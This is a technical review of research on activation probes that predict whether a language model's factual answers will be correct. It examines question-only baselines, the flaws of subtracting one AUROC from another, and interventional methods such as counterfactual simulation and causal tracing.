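A probe trained on a model's activations can often predict whether the model's answer will be correct. Researchers sometimes take this as evidence that the model has information about its own knowledge, but a probe can also succeed by recognizing easy questions. If a model gets most geography questions right and most history questions wrong, a probe that detects only the topic can predict most of its results. To check for this without an intervention, a researcher can train a second predictor on the question alone.

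In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) made this comparison for factual questions, mainly with Llama-3-8B. Their probe, a three-layer network, used the model's activation just before the answer began to predict whether the answer would be correct.

### Three shortcuts

Some datasets have incomplete answer labels. For a question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, the only correct answer in ParaRel is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A probe trained on such labels may learn to predict failure whenever a question is about someone's field of work.

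The domain of a question is another shortcut. Llama's accuracy in each ParaRel domain tends to be near 0 or 1, so a predictor can do well by recognizing the domain. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in one domain and 10% in another of equal size. A predictor that uses only the domain then has an AUROC of 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90, although it does no better than chance within each domain.

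The type of question matters too, because a model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing. On Mintaka, Llama answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of questions with a numerical answer.

Seo and colleagues also mention questions whose answers change over time, such as Barack Obama's age. They expect that other shortcuts remain undiscovered, so they try to estimate the combined effect of all shortcuts.

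### The approximate question-side effect

Their second predictor uses sBERT, an encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a vector. A separately trained network then predicts from this vector whether Llama will answer correctly. Its score is the *approximate question-side effect* (AQE). Seo and colleagues assume that sBERT captures the topic and type of a question about as well as Llama does, but knows so few facts that its knowledge is unrelated to Llama's. They attribute the rest of the probe's score to the model's awareness of its own knowledge:

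$$\text{awareness} \approx \text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AQE}$$

The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance performance. When the domains are separated, the test domains are absent from training. The Explain dataset contains requests for open-ended explanations of a person, place or other subject.

| Dataset | Change | Probe | Question alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | None | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 |
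| ParaRel | Domains separated | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 |
| Mintaka | None | 77.09 | 66.67 | 10.42 |
| Mintaka | Yes-or-no and numerical questions removed | 75.70 | 64.06 | 11.64 |
| Mintaka | The same, with domains separated | 72.79 | 61.62 | 11.17 |
| HotpotQA | None | 80.58 | 70.14 | 10.44 |
| HotpotQA | Comparison questions removed | 73.17 | 55.37 | 17.80 |
| Explain | None | 84.68 | 69.40 | 15.28 |
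| Explain | Domains separated | 68.55 | 61.89 | 6.66 |

Two of these gaps differ from the published ones. For HotpotQA, the paper gives a baseline of 70.14 in one table and 68.37 in another, and uses the lower figure to get a gap of 12.21. But 68.37 is also the baseline for another dataset, HaluEval. HaluEval's share of wrong answers appears in the same HotpotQA column, where the shares of right and wrong answers add up to 105%, so 70.14 is more likely to be correct. The published gap for Mintaka, 8.54, comes from subtracting HaluEval's accuracy baseline, 68.55, instead of Mintaka's AUROC baseline.

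The main finding still holds after these corrections. On ParaRel, a predictor without access to Llama's activations scored within about 6 points of one with access, and the result was similar for the larger Llama-3-70B, where the probe scored 89.88 and the predictor using only the question scored 85.98.

Seo and colleagues also claim that removing shortcuts makes the gap larger, so that probes rely more on information about the model. The gap does grow on ParaRel and HotpotQA, but with the right baseline it hardly changes on Mintaka and falls by more than half on Explain. On HotpotQA without comparison questions, the gap nearly disappears when measured by accuracy (76.31% for the probe and 76.03% for the question alone).

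### Subtracting one AUROC from another

AUROC doesn't add up across sources of information, so a larger gap need not mean more awareness. Suppose the question and the model's knowledge provide independent signals. For each signal, the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, with centers $d$ standard deviations apart. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the best combination of the two signals gives

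$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad\qquad d_{\text{both}}^2 = d_{\text{question}}^2 + d_{\text{model}}^2$$

On the original ParaRel, scores of 82.61 for the question alone and 88.76 for both signals together imply that the model's signal would score about 78 by itself. With the domains separated, the same calculation gives 69. The gap doubles, from 6.15 to 12.79, even though the signal it is supposed to measure gets weaker. Real signals may not fit these assumptions, but the example shows that one can't compare gaps between datasets with different baselines.

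With the domains separated, a question-only predictor trained on fifteen of them cannot learn which of the others Llama answers most accurately, so its score of 57.55 measures only the question-side information that carries over to new domains. The probe has the same limitation, and its fall from 88.76 to 70.34 may come partly from losing a shortcut and partly from having learned features of the activations that mean something else in new domains.

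### Famous names and stronger outside predictors

The assumption that sBERT's knowledge is unrelated to Llama's is doubtful. Seo and colleagues argue that a self-aware model that is weak in history but knows about Abraham Lincoln would recognize this exception. But a small encoder might also predict success on questions about Lincoln, because his name is common in text and models tend to know more about famous people. AQE may therefore count some of what correlates with Llama's knowledge as a mere property of the question. It may also miss aspects of difficulty that only a larger encoder can detect, which would make the gap too large.

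Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested much stronger outside predictors. They trained probes on the activations of three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using each model to predict its own correctness and that of the other two. They also used an embedding model of similar size as an outside predictor. On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. For Llama-3.1-8B on Mintaka, the model's own activations beat those of the best other language model by only 0.2 points of AUROC, although the models and probes differ somewhat from those of Seo and colleagues. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to names and nouns, familiarity with those words still accounted for much of the predictive performance on factual questions.

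Another model's activations may contain information about whether that model knows the answer. This would help predict the first model's correctness too, because the models agreed on correctness for about 80% of factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the other model's activations did by 1.5 to 3.4 points for factual questions, but no better for mathematics. This selection puts probes trained on the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because that model succeeds exactly where the first one fails, so information about its own success is misleading. The advantage is good evidence that some of the information is specific to each model, but its size doesn't apply to ordinary questions.

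*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reached a more negative conclusion with a different method. It trained a language model to predict whether many models' answers were correct, and found that the predictor was no less accurate when judging models other than itself.

A cleaner control compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, since a predictor that uses only the question must give both the same score. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that reuse the same layers several times. Adding activations from early in the reasoning to question difficulty did little to improve predictions of correctness across questions, but those activations still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. This control can't be used on the probe that Seo and colleagues trained, because that probe reads the activation before the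 answer begins, when the two attempts are still identical.

When a probe can read the answer, it needs to be compared with a predictor that uses only the answer's text. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes in the usual setting. The study also included a task without such cues, in which an ant moves around a grid and a proposed answer gives its final position. The wrong answers were the true positions from other problems, so a predictor given only the proposed answer scored exactly 0.500. On short paths, a probe reached 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own output.

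### A single confidence score

Seo and colleagues don't apply AQE to token-probability confidence. They argue that a single number is too compressed to contain a question's topic or type, and so mostly reflects the model. But that number can still correlate with both. For example, if a model is both more confident and more often correct on yes-or-no questions, its confidence will predict correctness partly through question type.

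Their own results suggest this happens. The AUROC of confidence fell from 74.88 to 68.82 on HotpotQA after they removed comparison questions, and from 71.03 to 59.51 on ParaRel when they separated the domains. Poor transfer to new domains probably doesn't explain this, because the confidence method learns almost nothing from the training questions. One could test whether it happens by predicting correctness from the question's vector with and without the confidence score, much as the abstention study did with GPT-4o.

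Confidence was more useful when the prompt told the model to answer in one word. On ParaRel with separated domains, this raised confidence's AUROC to 73.12, above the probe's 70.34. On Explain, confidence remained worse than the probe (62.28 compared with 68.55).

### Features with a known causal role

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used interventions to choose which features to predict from. They reasoned that a feature the model uses to solve a task should remain a good predictor when irrelevant parts of the prompt change, while a feature that merely correlates with success may not.

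Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts from a known algorithm for the task and uses DAS to find where the model stores an intermediate value. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", that value is the position of the correct name, which is second. The researcher copies the stored value into other sentences that the model completes correctly. In a sentence that introduces Anna and then Tom, the output should become "Tom". Over $k$ such sentences, the score is

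$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{output}_i = \text{expected output}_i\big]$$

and a high score predicts that the model's original answer was correct. A second version uses token probabilities instead of matching outputs.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: completing names, deciding whether a price lay between two bounds (PriceTag), recalling facts about entities (RAVEL), answering MMLU questions and following instructions (UnlearnHP). Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROC for one altered version of each task, using the best of several confidence measures.

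| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency format | 96% to 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, different language | 98% to 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 90% to 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 65% to 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
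| UnlearnHP, longer prompt | 97% to 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten such tests, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. Confidence scored higher on the unaltered MMLU questions (0.810, compared with 0.785 for counterfactual simulation). Huang and colleagues suggest that these questions, which range from law to algebra, share only the multiple-choice format, so researchers know little about the algorithm the model uses to answer them. Scores also depend on the version of counterfactual simulation used. With the version based on token probabilities, the PriceTag score in the table would be 0.624, no better than the baselines.

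Comparing two ordinary probes, one trained at the last prompt token and one on the features with a known causal role, shows how much of the improvement comes from the choice of features. On the altered prompts in the table, the causal features raised AUROC from 0.607 to 0.806 for names, from 0.627 to 0.693 for PriceTag and from 0.858 to 0.917 for RAVEL. They made practically no difference on MMLU or UnlearnHP, so the advantage of counterfactual simulation over probing on those two tasks must come from running the interventions rather than from the choice of features.

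For names and prices, a researcher who knows the algorithm can calculate the correct answer, so these results demonstrate the principle more than they solve a practical problem. RAVEL is a more useful case. Even the part of the activation outside the causal features predicted correctness there, with an AUROC of 0.859 on unaltered prompts and 0.812 in a new language. Good prediction on familiar questions was therefore weak evidence of what the model used.

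Features that affect a model's output don't always predict whether its answer will be correct. Huang and colleagues found early-layer features that strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

### Tracing a probe and an answer together

Interventions can also test whether a probe's prediction depends on the same parts of the model as the answer. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, using five datasets that mostly require recalling facts. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the share that would be correct.

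They then used causal tracing, with zeros instead of noisy embeddings for the subject's name. If $m$ is the probability of the correct answer's first token and $p$ is the probe's output, their hypothesis is

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

so an activation that recovers half of the answer's lost probability should also recover half of the probe's lost confidence. This predicted the restored probabilities well, with $R^2$ above 0.6 in most cases. In 403 of 414 tests on single questions, the fit was significantly better than after shuffling the locations. Setting whole attention or feed-forward updates to zero gave a similar result for 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, though with a median $R^2$ of only 0.33.

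Teplica and colleagues conclude that the same parts of the model produce the answer and the probe's confidence, but they report no question-only baseline. Zeroing the name "Abdullah Ahmad Badawi" removes the information needed to recall his religion and any sign that he is well known, so it would also affect a probe that relied only on fame. In one exception, a question about the owner of Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" lowered the probability of the correct answer but raised the probe's confidence.

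Removing layers is a better test in this respect, because the question stays the same and a predictor that uses only the question would always give the same prediction. After layers were removed, the probe's average output followed the model's accuracy better than expected by chance in 27 of 38 combinations. But removing a layer can lower both numbers by damaging the model's general language processing. The averages also don't show whether the probe can tell which questions the model answers correctly. For Llama 2 13B on one set of science questions, the fit between changes in accuracy and in probe output was among the best in the study ($R^2$ = 0.84), yet the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.501, where 0.5 is chance.

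A more specific intervention would change what the model knows without changing the questions. A researcher could fine-tune a model on the answers to half of the questions it gets wrong, much as Trinh and colleagues added facts to models to test context attribution. The question-only predictor's scores would stay the same. If the original probe detects the model's knowledge, its predictions should rise for the questions the model has learned to answer and stay low for the rest.
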